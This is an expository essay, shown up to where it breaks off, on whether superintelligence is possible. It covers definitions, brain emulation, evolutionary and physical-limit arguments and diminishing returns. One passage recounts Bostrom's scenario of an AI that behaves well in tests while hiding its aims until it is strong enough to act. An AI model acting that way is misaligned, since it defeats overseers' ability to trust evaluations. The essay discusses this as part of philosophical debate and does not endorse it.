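# Is superintelligence possible? What theory and machine performance can each show

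## What is claimed, and what would count as showing it

Superintelligence is a mind or system that greatly exceeds the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a machine about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. As far as anyone knows, no superintelligence exists, so arguments that one is possible have to rest either on theory about brains, computers and intelligence or on what machines can already do. How much such arguments can establish depends on what "possible" means and what counts as intelligence.

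### Definitions of superintelligence

The earliest definition that people still quote is from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. A machine that surpassed people at everything except designing machines would not cause one.

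Philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". This definition is looser than Good's in one respect, since "virtually all" allows a few exceptions.

The most demanding definition comes from Google DeepMind. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It reserves "artificial superintelligence", or ASI, for one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Its example of such a group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of a whole research field or a large corporation, working on a single problem for ten years. A superintelligence would reliably do better than this group, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

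The experts in this thought experiment have only the technology and textbooks of 2010. Better tools make people more capable, so without this limit a bar defined by human performance would rise as tools improved. In the extreme case, the experts could spend their ten years building a superintelligence and then use it to solve the problem. Genewein and colleagues also considered, but decided against, a still higher bar, on which a system counts only if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference.

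These definitions differ enough that an argument can succeed for one and fail for another. Genewein and colleagues concede that a machine performing at expert level, but no higher, across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, though it would not meet their own definition. They also let a single superintelligence consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so a system could meet their definition partly through the number of its copies.

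The definitions all require breadth. A pocket calculator multiplies long numbers faster and more reliably than any person, so if greatly exceeding the best human at one task were enough, the calculators sold since the 1970s would count as superintelligent. Good recognized this early, in a passage reproduced in organism.earth's collection of his quotations. He said machines were faster than people at routine calculation and made fewer mistakes, but had less imagination. Tests of economic value also fail to exclude narrow tools. The online *Superintelligence Reading Group*, which worked through Bostrom's book, noted that companies already pay more for some machines than for a human worker, and that in this sense a microscope might count as "super-human". Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because both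 systems are narrow.

But breadth is a matter of degree, and machines acquire it unevenly. Genewein and colleagues expect the first human-level AI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are. They treat intelligence as a continuum, following a formal measure that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks, so they see no need for a sharp line between AGI and superintelligence.

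### Three claims about possibility

A person who says that superintelligence is possible may mean any of the following:

- It is possible in physics: the laws of nature allow such a thing to exist.
- It is possible to build: people or their machines could find and carry out some way to make it.
- It is reachable by present methods: continuing today's way of training AI would produce it.

Philosophers who study possibility draw similar distinctions. In *The Epistemology of Modality*, a 2021 revision of an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner call something physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature. Their example of a technological limit is that nobody can travel from Rome to New York in under three hours, though the trip would break no law of nature. If present methods can produce superintelligence, then people can build it, and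 if people can build it, then physics allows it. The reverse does not follow, so showing only that physics allows superintelligence leaves the other two claims open.

Before 1903, for example, people could already see from birds that physics lets a heavy body fly under its own power, but this did not settle whether people could fly. The nineteenth-century Scientific American article *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* called for a material as strong, rigid and light as a goose quill, identified none, and described flying as "theoretically practicable, but practically impracticable".

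The astronomer Simon Newcomb worked the objection out in more detail in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901). He granted that a model bird with a real bird's weight and wing motion would fly, but he saw a problem in making it larger. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight, its wing area by only four, and its engine power by something in between. The smallest machine therefore has the best chance, and Newcomb expected the first successful flyer to be made by a watchmaker and to carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought a machine that carried a man would require "the discovery of some new metal or some new force".

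In October 1903, Newcomb thought it quite likely that the twentieth century would find the natural forces for flying from continent to continent, according to a line preserved on the quotation site Todayinsci. He did not claim that physics forbids human flight or that people would never manage it, but he denied that anyone could do it with what engineers already had. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* later quoted this denial in its strongest form, as a "demonstration" that no combination of known substances, machines and forces could give practical long-distance flight.

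The Wright brothers flew eight weeks after the October article, using wood, cloth and a petrol engine. Newcomb was right that doubling a machine's dimensions gives it four times the wing area and eight times the weight. His error lay entirely in his claim about present methods. Lift also grows with the square of airspeed, so the doubled machine can carry its weight by flying about 1.4 times as fast, and a builder can make a large wing from a light braced frame instead of a stiff metal sheet.

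This does not show that confident sceptics are always wrong. Newcomb was right to warn against the inference "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible", even though his own example turned out to be wrong. The largest flier he could point to was the condor, which weighs much less than a man, so birds had not shown that anything large enough to carry a person could fly. Similarly, the human brain shows that human-level intelligence is possible, but anyone who claims that a higher level is possible needs a further argument.

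### How anyone can know that something is possible

Philosophers have proposed many ways of coming to know what is possible. Four of them cover most of what people say about superintelligence.

The safest evidence that something is possible is an actual instance of it. An earlier version of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry states the principle that whatever is the case is possible, so anyone who sees a cup on the left side of the table knows that the cup can be there. An existence argument starts from this principle and infers that something is possible because an actual thing already does it or nearly does it. Such arguments become contestable when the actual thing only nearly does it.

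When there is no instance of the thing itself, a similar instance may show that it is possible. Roca-Royes (2023), in *Inductive Knowability of the Modal*, gives the example of surviving a six-hour cardiac arrest. A person who has never had one can still know that they could survive it, because somebody else did. The reasoning is that if something happened to one thing with a certain feature, it can also happen to another thing with that feature. Roca-Royes calls a feature that supports this inference an epistemic anchor. Without an anchor, we can't use this method to learn whether something is possible. For instance, nobody knows whether iron could be transparent by this method, because nobody has observed a transparent thing that is similar to iron in the relevant respect.

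Most arguments from machine performance to superintelligence rely on similarity, so they depend on which system is chosen for comparison. A program that beats every human at chess has some things in common with a program that would beat every human at everything, such as running on a computer and improving with practice. The chess program is evidence that superintelligence is possible only if those similarities are relevant.

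A well-supported theory can show more to be possible than either kind of instance can. The philosopher Bob Fischer, whose view Mallozzi and colleagues describe, holds that people are justified in believing an extraordinary claim about possibility only if they are justified in believing some theory from which it follows. In his view, they should choose the theory as scientists ordinarily do, by its simplicity and similar virtues. Engineers reason in a similar way whenever they approve a bridge with an untried design. The conclusion can be no more secure than the theory. Arguments about superintelligence can appeal to physics, which is very well supported, and to theories of intelligence, which are much less settled.

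That leaves coherent imagination, which some philosophers defend. Stephen Yablo, also as described by Mallozzi and colleagues, treats being able to imagine a situation as evidence that it is possible, though this evidence is fallible, as eyesight is. David Chalmers goes further and argues that whatever an ideal reasoner could coherently conceive is possible in the broadest sense.

Being able to imagine a superintelligence is still weak evidence that one is possible. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen, whose objection appears in the earlier Stanford entry, points out that anyone can imagine mathematicians announcing the proof of a theorem, but this does nothing to show that the theorem is provable. One would have to imagine the proof, or something close to it. People who imagine a superintelligence mostly imagine cured diseases, finished theorems and astonished experts, not the workings that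 would produce them. If they could imagine those workings in enough detail, they would be well on the way to building one.

A second difficulty remains even if Chalmers is right. Ideal conceiving would establish only a kind of possibility that is broader than physical possibility. A ship that travels faster than light, for example, is easy to describe without contradiction, but physics rules it out. So even ideal conceiving would not establish the weakest of the three claims.

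The legal scholar John Danaher has complained that the debate gives too much weight to bare possibility. His *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) compares Bostrom with philosophers of religion who defend belief in God against the evidence of suffering. They reply that suffering that looks pointless may, for all anyone knows, serve some good beyond human understanding, so no amount of it counts against God. Bostrom similarly argues that an AI that behaves well in every test may, for all anyone knows, be concealing its aims until it is strong enough to act on them. On Danaher's reading, this threatens to make all evidence of good behaviour worthless.

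Danaher sees two ways to respond. One is to treat the result as absurd and blame an "absurdly low modal standard", meaning that participants in the debate require too little support for claims that something could happen. The other is to take the scenario seriously, in which case people should shut down AI research altogether. Danaher does not choose between them, and ends by asking participants to settle what the standard should be.

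The complaint is about what a superintelligence might do, and Danaher does not dispute that one could exist. But the request for a standard also applies to claims about existence. A reasonable standard would require people to say which of the three claims they are defending and how they know it. They should not use an argument that physics allows superintelligence as a reason to think that more training will produce it.

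### Performance and understanding

All the definitions so far concern what a system does. If superintelligence means very high performance over a very wide range of tasks, then high performance over a fairly wide range is direct evidence about it, even if nobody knows how the system works. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who define superintelligence as AI that vastly outstrips human intelligence, make this point in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), an online supplement to their book. They write that their claims don't rest on a theory of intelligence, just as seeing a truck coming doesn't require a model of its engine.

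The difficulty with this approach is that the definition does not fix the tasks, how to combine the scores, or what score counts as success. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades families of AGI definitions, gives performance definitions only a partial mark on one of its criteria. Anyone can measure results once there is a set of tasks, but the person making the claim usually chooses the tasks and the scoring. A machine may then be "general" only over the tasks its makers had in mind.

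Other definitions concern what happens inside the system, such as whether it understands, learns or has experiences. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) describes a view on which an AI could meet every benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) and only simulate intelligence, because it lacks subjective experience. On that view, no test result could settle whether an AI is intelligent. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) objects that performance definitions leave out the architecture that makes intelligence genuine. It also cites Chen and colleagues, who argued in *Nature* that leading language models already satisfy reasonable standards for general intelligence. The two sides could accept the same account of what these models have done and still differ on whether they are intelligent.

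A middle position is probably the most useful one for interpreting evidence. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence* points to a distinction from psychological research on intelligence testing, between what an agent knows and its capacity to acquire and use knowledge. Performance can still be evidence of that capacity, provided the system could not have prepared for the tasks by storing answers.

Good defined the ultraintelligent machine by its performance, but he believed that people would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought to design one. These views are compatible, because a theory might be necessary for making a superintelligence but not for recognising one. The physicist David Deutsch goes further, arguing that performance cannot count as evidence of general intelligence until there is a theory of what general intelligence is.

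The dispute is therefore partly about whether arguments from brains, physics and computation can show more than that superintelligence is "possible in physics". It is also about whether the record of what machines have done supports either of the narrower claims, or supports neither until someone has the theory Deutsch asks for.

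## Arguments from the human brain and from physics

The human brain is a physical object that produces human-level intelligence. Most theoretical arguments for superintelligence start from this fact and then try to show that intelligence far above the human level is also possible. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gave the most careful version in *The Singularity*. He broke Good's idea of an intelligence explosion into premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

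Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument is:

1. AI will exist at some point.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.
4. Therefore, AI++ will exist at some point.

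The first premise has a time limit of centuries, and the other two have limits of decades. Each also has the qualification "absent defeaters", which covers wars, shortages, decisions to stop, and anything else that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to make more intelligent systems. The time limits and defeaters matter for forecasting but much less for possibility, because a machine that people could build but choose not to is still possible.

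### Emulating a brain

Chalmers's main argument for the first premise has three steps. The brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. People will be able to emulate this machine by simulating its internal processes closely enough to approximately reproduce its patterns of behaviour. An emulation that behaves like a human would be AI, because Chalmers stipulates that behaviour alone measures intelligence for this argument. Some philosophers deny that any computer could model a brain, but Chalmers points out that his argument does not require an ordinary computer. If brains exploit some unusual physical process, engineers could try to exploit it too.

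The second step depends on what computers can simulate. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing conjectured that one simple kind of machine, the universal Turing machine, can compute everything that people would naturally regard as computable. This conjecture is about mathematical functions. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), the physicist David Deutsch turned it into a claim about nature, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. It holds that a universal computer, working by finite means, can perfectly simulate any finite physical system that can exist. The simulation is perfect in the sense that, with the right program, no experiment could distinguish the computer's outputs from those of the original system.

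Deutsch presents the principle as an empirical claim, not a truth of logic. Calculators work because the laws of physics permit processes that add and multiply, and those laws could have been different. Like the conservation of energy, the principle is too general for a single experiment to refute, but a well-tested theory that contradicted it would count against it. The principle fails for Turing machines in classical physics, where a system's possible states form a continuum and a machine with discrete states can only approximate them. Deutsch argued that a universal quantum computer avoids this problem, and that the known forces of nature are consistent with such a computer simulating every real finite system.

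Emulating a brain probably doesn't need a quantum computer, since Chalmers asks only for approximate patterns of behaviour. The principle is therefore stronger than the argument requires in this respect. But the argument also needs a limit on how long a simulation takes and a way to find the right program, and the principle provides neither. Finding the program for a brain means scanning the tissue and knowing which details matter.

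Estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a human brain vary widely. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, give about 1,000 operations per second for a very simple model of one neuron and 1.2 million for an electrically realistic one. A more detailed model would multiply the second figure by another 1,000 to 10,000. The brain has just under 100 billion neurons, so emulating all of it in real time would take between 10^14 and 10^21 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10^16. Hardware in 2012 was therefore already fast enough for the simplest models, but people did not know what to run on it.

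The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky objected that the brain may be too complex to emulate. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), allowed roughly a century for simulating cells and their connections, another for the remaining structure, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these "seat-of-the-pants estimates are not science". They are at least a reasonable guess, and the task has a known endpoint because a working brain is available to copy.

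The emulation argument strongly supports the claim that human-level AI is physically possible, and moderately supports the claim that people could build it. It provides almost no support for the claim that present methods will achieve it, because developers today train AI systems on data rather than copying brains.

### Repeating what evolution did

Chalmers's other argument for the first premise is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of this argument. In one, engineers rerun evolution on a computer. In the other, evolution's success shows only that the problem isn't extremely hard, and engineers solve it in their own way.

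Rerunning evolution by brute force looks hopeless. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the animals alive at any time have about 10^25 neurons in total. Simulating that many neurons through a billion years of evolution, and finishing within one year, would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. Another century of growth in computing power at its historical rate would still fall short. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation needed, because much of natural selection acted on things like immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom can't say whether the reduction would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

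The other version assumes that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom explain why our own existence may not show this. Suppose that human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had succeeded, just as they would if it succeeded almost everywhere. This is an observation selection effect, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved.

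How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about probability, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were randomly selected from all the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more people in them. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, and learning it cancels that difference, so the odds are even.

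The Self-Indication Assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers. This would outweigh almost any biological evidence to the contrary. The assumption also implies that you should be certain the world contains infinitely many observers like you, provided you gave this any positive probability to begin with. Many people will see that as a reason to distrust the assumption.

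Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the argument needs evidence that the selection effect could not have produced. Observers must find that intelligence evolved once in their own ancestry, but they need not find anything like it in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows evolved similar abilities, and their last common ancestor with us lived about 300 million years ago. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) reports evidence suggesting that birds and mammals developed their complex neural circuits independently. These cases make it less likely that the evolution of clever animals from ones with simple nervous systems depended on extraordinary luck. They leave open whether luck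 was necessary for the first neurons, which all these animals inherited, or for the evolution of humans from clever animals, which has happened in only one surviving lineage.

The timing of human evolution gives some further evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983 that human evolution required a few "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than the Earth remains habitable. The economist Robin Hanson compared this to picking several locks by trial and error within an hour, counting only the attempts that succeed. In those attempts, a lock that would normally take a million years to pick takes about as long as one that would normally take ten hours. The time left over at the end is also about as long as the gap between hard steps. Since the Earth has perhaps a billion habitable years left, the number of hard steps is probably small, and Shulman and Bostrom infer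 that at most one has occurred since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

A single hard step would be enough to cause trouble if it were the step that made us intelligent. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, compared eight published lists of hard steps, and all eight include the origin of our species. But they propose that there may have been no hard steps at all. On their account, humans arrived late because the Earth's surface took billions of years to become suitable for complex life. They don't claim to have refuted Carter's model, and *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* credits the model with giving the simplest explanation of why we see no sign of intelligence elsewhere.

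Which evolutionary steps were hard matters for AI because engineers can skip some of them, such as the origin of life and of complex cells. The selection effect weakens only the inference that people could find human-level intelligence by searching. It doesn't weaken the claim that physics allows such intelligence, because at least one brain exists, however rare intelligence is. Brain emulation also avoids the selection effect, since it copies the result of evolution's search. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects do not cripple the evolutionary argument. In 2012, Chalmers accepted that the doubts were serious enough to give that argument a secondary role and rely on emulation to support the first premise.

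### Whether there is room above the human level

Even a perfect emulation of a human brain would be only as intelligent as that human. To argue for greater intelligence, Chalmers relies on an "extendible method", a way of creating intelligence that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously extendible, since getting better at it does not produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation has the same problem, because beyond a certain accuracy, improving an emulation makes it a more faithful copy but not a more intelligent one.

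So the best argument for Chalmers's first premise gives little direct support to the second. He replies that other ways of making AI would be extendible. If people produced AI by machine learning, they could improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. If emulation came first, researchers could experiment on emulated brains and modify them in ways they could never try on living people. His reply is plausible, but it assumes that there is a level of intelligence above the human one for these methods to reach.

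Chalmers's main reason for thinking so is that a ceiling at the human level would be a strange coincidence. The computer scientist Drew McDermott, one of his critics, granted that it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilization were also the maximum possible. Humans are the only species on Earth to have built a civilization, and they did so soon after they became able to, so they are probably not far above that minimum. Nothing connects the minimum with the limits of computation. But the argument supports only the claim that intelligence can go higher than ours, and gives little indication of how much higher. Chalmers concedes, "I do not have a knockdown argument that AI++ is possible."

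The logician Selmer Bringsjord raised a more technical objection. He argued that machines equivalent to Turing machines can never create anything computationally more powerful than themselves, and so can never lead to superintelligence. Chalmers answered that greater intelligence does not require greater computational power in this sense. If brains are equivalent to Turing machines, then mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein all belong to the same computational class, and there is no sign that Einstein had the highest intelligence possible within it.

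People also cite the variation among humans. The best mathematicians have brains of about the same size, energy use and design as everyone else's, yet they can do things that most people couldn't do in any amount of time. This shows that average human ability is not the upper limit. It suggests that the ability of the best human so far isn't either, since the best of a larger population would probably be somewhat better. The gain from a larger population alone would be small. If ability followed a bell curve even at the extremes, the best of ten billion people would be about 6.4 standard deviations above average, and the best of a hundred billion about 6.7.

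Variation among people is therefore weak evidence that intelligence far above ours is possible. Human height varies too, and there is no reason to think that the tallest person so far has reached the limit. But a person ten metres tall with normal proportions could not stand up, because weight increases faster with height than bone strength does. Newcomb raised the same kind of problem about flying machines. Minds may have no similar problem, but we can't infer that from the differences between people.

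Size is another candidate. A human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, while a computer can fill a building, so computers avoid a real constraint on human intelligence. But more tissue is not enough by itself. An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's, yet the review that Shulman and Bostrom cite rates elephants as comparable to apes. Nobody knows how to attach another hundred billion neurons to an emulated brain so that it thinks better. The argument from size therefore also needs an extendible method that makes good use of the added size.

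### Speed, copies and shared learning

Some ways to exceed human performance do not require a better way of thinking. Carl Shulman lists the basic ones in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*: people can copy software, edit it easily, and run it faster on faster hardware. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* names three possible results. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

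Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and their signals travel at up to about 120 metres per second. Transistors switch billions of times a second, and signals in electronics travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. An emulation could therefore plausibly run 1,000 times faster than the brain it copies. At that speed, it would do a year's thinking in under nine hours and a forty-year career's in about two weeks.

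Speed does not help a mind solve problems that it could not solve in any amount of time. A dog that thought 1,000 times faster would not discover calculus. Humans can use extra time better than dogs because they can write down intermediate results, check them and build new tools for thinking. Researchers dispute whether some ideas would still be out of human reach. If minds differ only in speed and memory, as Deutsch maintains, then enough of both would provide every ability that a quality superintelligence could have.

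AI systems could be numerous as well as fast, because programs can be copied. Training a human expert takes over twenty years, but anyone with the hardware can copy a trained program in minutes. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for ten years, developers could run about ten billion copies of today's AI for each one they run now, which is more than the number of people on Earth. Even if spending stopped growing, the computing cost of a fixed workload would fall about a millionfold over the same period. Genewein and colleagues warn that these are extrapolations, and that larger models or other uses might absorb much of the gain.

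A thousand copies of one expert are less useful than a thousand different experts, because the copies all have the same knowledge and blind spots. Emulating many different people would reduce this problem, as would letting the copies specialize and then share what they learn. Developers of artificial neural networks already do a version of this during training, when they run copies of a network on different data and combine the resulting changes. Combining what emulated brains learn would be much harder. People could copy whichever emulation had learned something useful, but to merge the memories of two emulations, they would need to know how brains store memories.

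If 50,000 emulations of varied human experts ran at 1,000 times human speed, they would need four days to do the ten years of expert work that Genewein and colleagues use as their bar for superintelligence. In a year, they could do a thousand years of it. If the problem needs only thinking, and the emulations can coordinate as well as people do, this system seems to meet the definition even if none of its thoughts are better than a human's. It would also arguably meet Good's definition, since the system as a whole would far surpass any individual.

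It would not meet Chalmers's definition, because he stipulates that greater speed alone is not greater intelligence. Yet he makes a similar point in his 2012 reply, where he imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years. He suggests that it would be as far above us as we are above dogs, if not mice. Doing five years' work in one second requires a speed-up of about 158 million times. At a speed-up of 1,000 times, the same team would need about 44 hours, which is still far beyond any human organisation.

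I take this to be the most secure route from human-level AI to superintelligence, provided that the definition counts output.

### Physical limits

Physics limits how fast and how efficiently any machine can compute. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, equal to kT ln 2, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. If a brain emulation needs 10^21 operations per second, the most demanding estimate, and each operation erases 100 bits, the minimum power is about 300 watts in real time, or 300 kilowatts at 1,000 times human speed. Present AI chips use very roughly a million times more energy per operation than this minimum, so a detailed emulation at that speed would be extremely expensive today. But Landauer's limit does not rule it out, and the limit applies only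 to erasing information, which some computer designs could largely avoid.

Hans Bremermann's limit, from the 1960s, is even less restrictive. He used quantum theory and the energy contained in matter to calculate that a kilogram can process at most about 10^50 bits per second. That is about 10^29 times the most demanding estimate for a brain. No one knows how to build a computer that comes close to this limit.

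The speed of light is more of a constraint, because it limits how large a fast mind can be. A nerve signal at 100 metres per second takes about a thousandth of a second to cross ten centimetres of brain. Light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so a machine that wide could have the same internal delays as a brain. A machine that thinks 1,000 times faster could be 300 metres across, the size of a large data centre. At the speed-up of 158 million in Chalmers's example, each mind would have to fit into about two millimetres. The one-second Manhattan Project therefore looks very doubtful, but the 44-hour one is well within the limit.

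Experiments could slow a fast mind much more than any of these limits. Cells take time to divide, and a year-long drug trial would feel like a thousand years to an emulation thinking 1,000 times faster than a human. If a tenth of a research project consists of waiting for experiments, thinking 1,000 times faster makes the project only 9.9 times faster. If half of it consists of waiting, the project goes less than twice as fast. Shulman and Bostrom mention an extreme case in which engineers evolve AI by giving simulated creatures robot bodies in the real world. This might take millions of years, because the robots could move only at real-world speed.

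A fast system could reduce the problem by running many experiments at once, simulating some of them, and choosing the rest more carefully. It would still be much further ahead of us in mathematics and programming than in medicine or geology. This matters for a definition of superintelligence that requires superiority across virtually all tasks.

These limits rule out omnipotence and, as Chalmers acknowledges, intelligence that grows forever, but they do not put a ceiling anywhere near the human level.

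### Diminishing returns

Chalmers's third premise is that slightly superhuman AI would lead to far superhuman AI. Like Good, he argues that better designers can build still better designers. The argument depends on his "proportionality thesis" that any gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. If each generation is 10% more capable than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase.

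Chalmers's argument requires only that some ability, such as programming, reinforces itself in this way by improving the systems that have it, and that other abilities people care about improve along with it. It does not require intelligence to be a single quantity.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a parody in which we train a "superteacher", someone who teaches better than every existing teacher. Since teachers also teach teachers, a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen. Chalmers suggests that we may not know how to produce the first superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. He thinks AI design may differ in these respects, but the parody shows that the proportionality thesis needs its own evidence.

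The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the evidence is poor. His target is the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He holds that so extraordinary a claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that several things count against it:

- Good ideas become harder to find. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold.
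- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's components can be sped up and the rest cannot, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster.
- Resources and physical laws get in the way. Chips overheat when designers pack transistors too densely, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 millionfold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains.

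Thorstad also warns against extending a growth curve indefinitely. A famous 1960 model projected from past trends that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average human led to an enormous difference in what they designed, "a computer and nothing of importance". Thorstad has two good replies. First, Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so the example is weak evidence about what happens after many rounds of improvement. Second, many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, so the example does not establish the link between intelligence and design ability that the thesis requires.

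Thorstad says his objections do not imply that the singularity hypothesis is physically impossible. They are mostly about how fast AI will improve. But diminishing returns can also affect whether superintelligence is possible, if they are steep enough. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, halving each time. The total gain never exceeds about 21%, so this path never reaches superintelligence. If the gains instead shrink as 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, so that the hundredth is a hundredth of the first, the total has no upper limit and the path eventually reaches superintelligence. That may not happen in any period people would care about, though, because it takes more than 600 generations just to double the starting level.

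Thorstad's examples don't show which kind of case AI resembles. Semiconductor research became much less productive, but chips kept improving for decades because companies put far more people and money into it. Growth was slow and increasingly expensive, but it wasn't approaching a fixed ceiling. Genewein and colleagues also expect growth to level off eventually in an S-shaped curve, but they say nobody knows where this will happen for AI that automates AI research.

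McDermott had raised the problem of shrinking gains in response to the original article. Chalmers replied in 2012 that his argument already assumes a minimum gain in each generation, so McDermott's point is an objection to the proportionality thesis. He also said that systems would not have to keep extending one method, since more intelligent systems would find new ones. Both replies are fair, but neither is evidence that the gains would stay large. Chalmers agreed that his argument may largely depend on this, and regretted that none of his commentators had focused on it.

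As a fallback, he argued that speed and numbers might produce something close to superintelligence even if algorithms stopped improving. Thorstad's point about computing power applies here, since doubling the number of experts on a problem rarely doubles the rate of progress. But the 50,000 fast emulations only have to work together about as well as 50,000 people do. They don't have to improve themselves or design a successor, and diminishing returns to AI research would affect them mainly by raising the cost of the hardware.

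## Formal definitions of intelligence and their upper limit

Anyone who says that a machine could be far more intelligent than people assumes that minds can be compared by intelligence. The writer Kevin Kelly disputes this in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his website The Technium. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

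### Whether the comparison needs a single scale

Kelly asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. Nobody has a measurement that could rank them. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns, far more than any person could, but it is much worse than a person at most other things. Kelly thinks machines are similar. Search engines already beat us at memory, and future machines will exceed us in many more ways, but he predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better".

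The definitions of superintelligence don't require anyone to rank all minds, though. Someone who runs faster than a sprinter and lifts more than a weightlifter is a better athlete than either, even if it is hard to rank the sprinter against the weightlifter. Similarly, a machine that outperforms the best humans on every task ranks higher than they do however we weight the tasks. If it loses on a few, humans rank higher only if those few count for a great deal. Psychologists do find that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, but the argument doesn't depend on this.

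So "meaningless" is too strong. Kelly's own prediction that no single entity will do everything better than us is meaningful and could turn out to be false. He makes it because engineers always face trade-offs, so a tool that does everything does each task less well than a specialised tool would. After two centuries of industry, machines as a class can outrun and outlift any person, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

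The trade-off limits a generalist only in comparison with specialists that have the same resources. A superintelligence has to beat people, and it may have far more resources than a brain. It could also contain many specialised programs and pass each task to the right one. Under Genewein and colleagues' definition, such a collection would count as one system.

### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

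In December 2025, two AI researchers argued in public about the word "general". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His example was chess, which people play badly because they don't have enough memory to search many lines of play.

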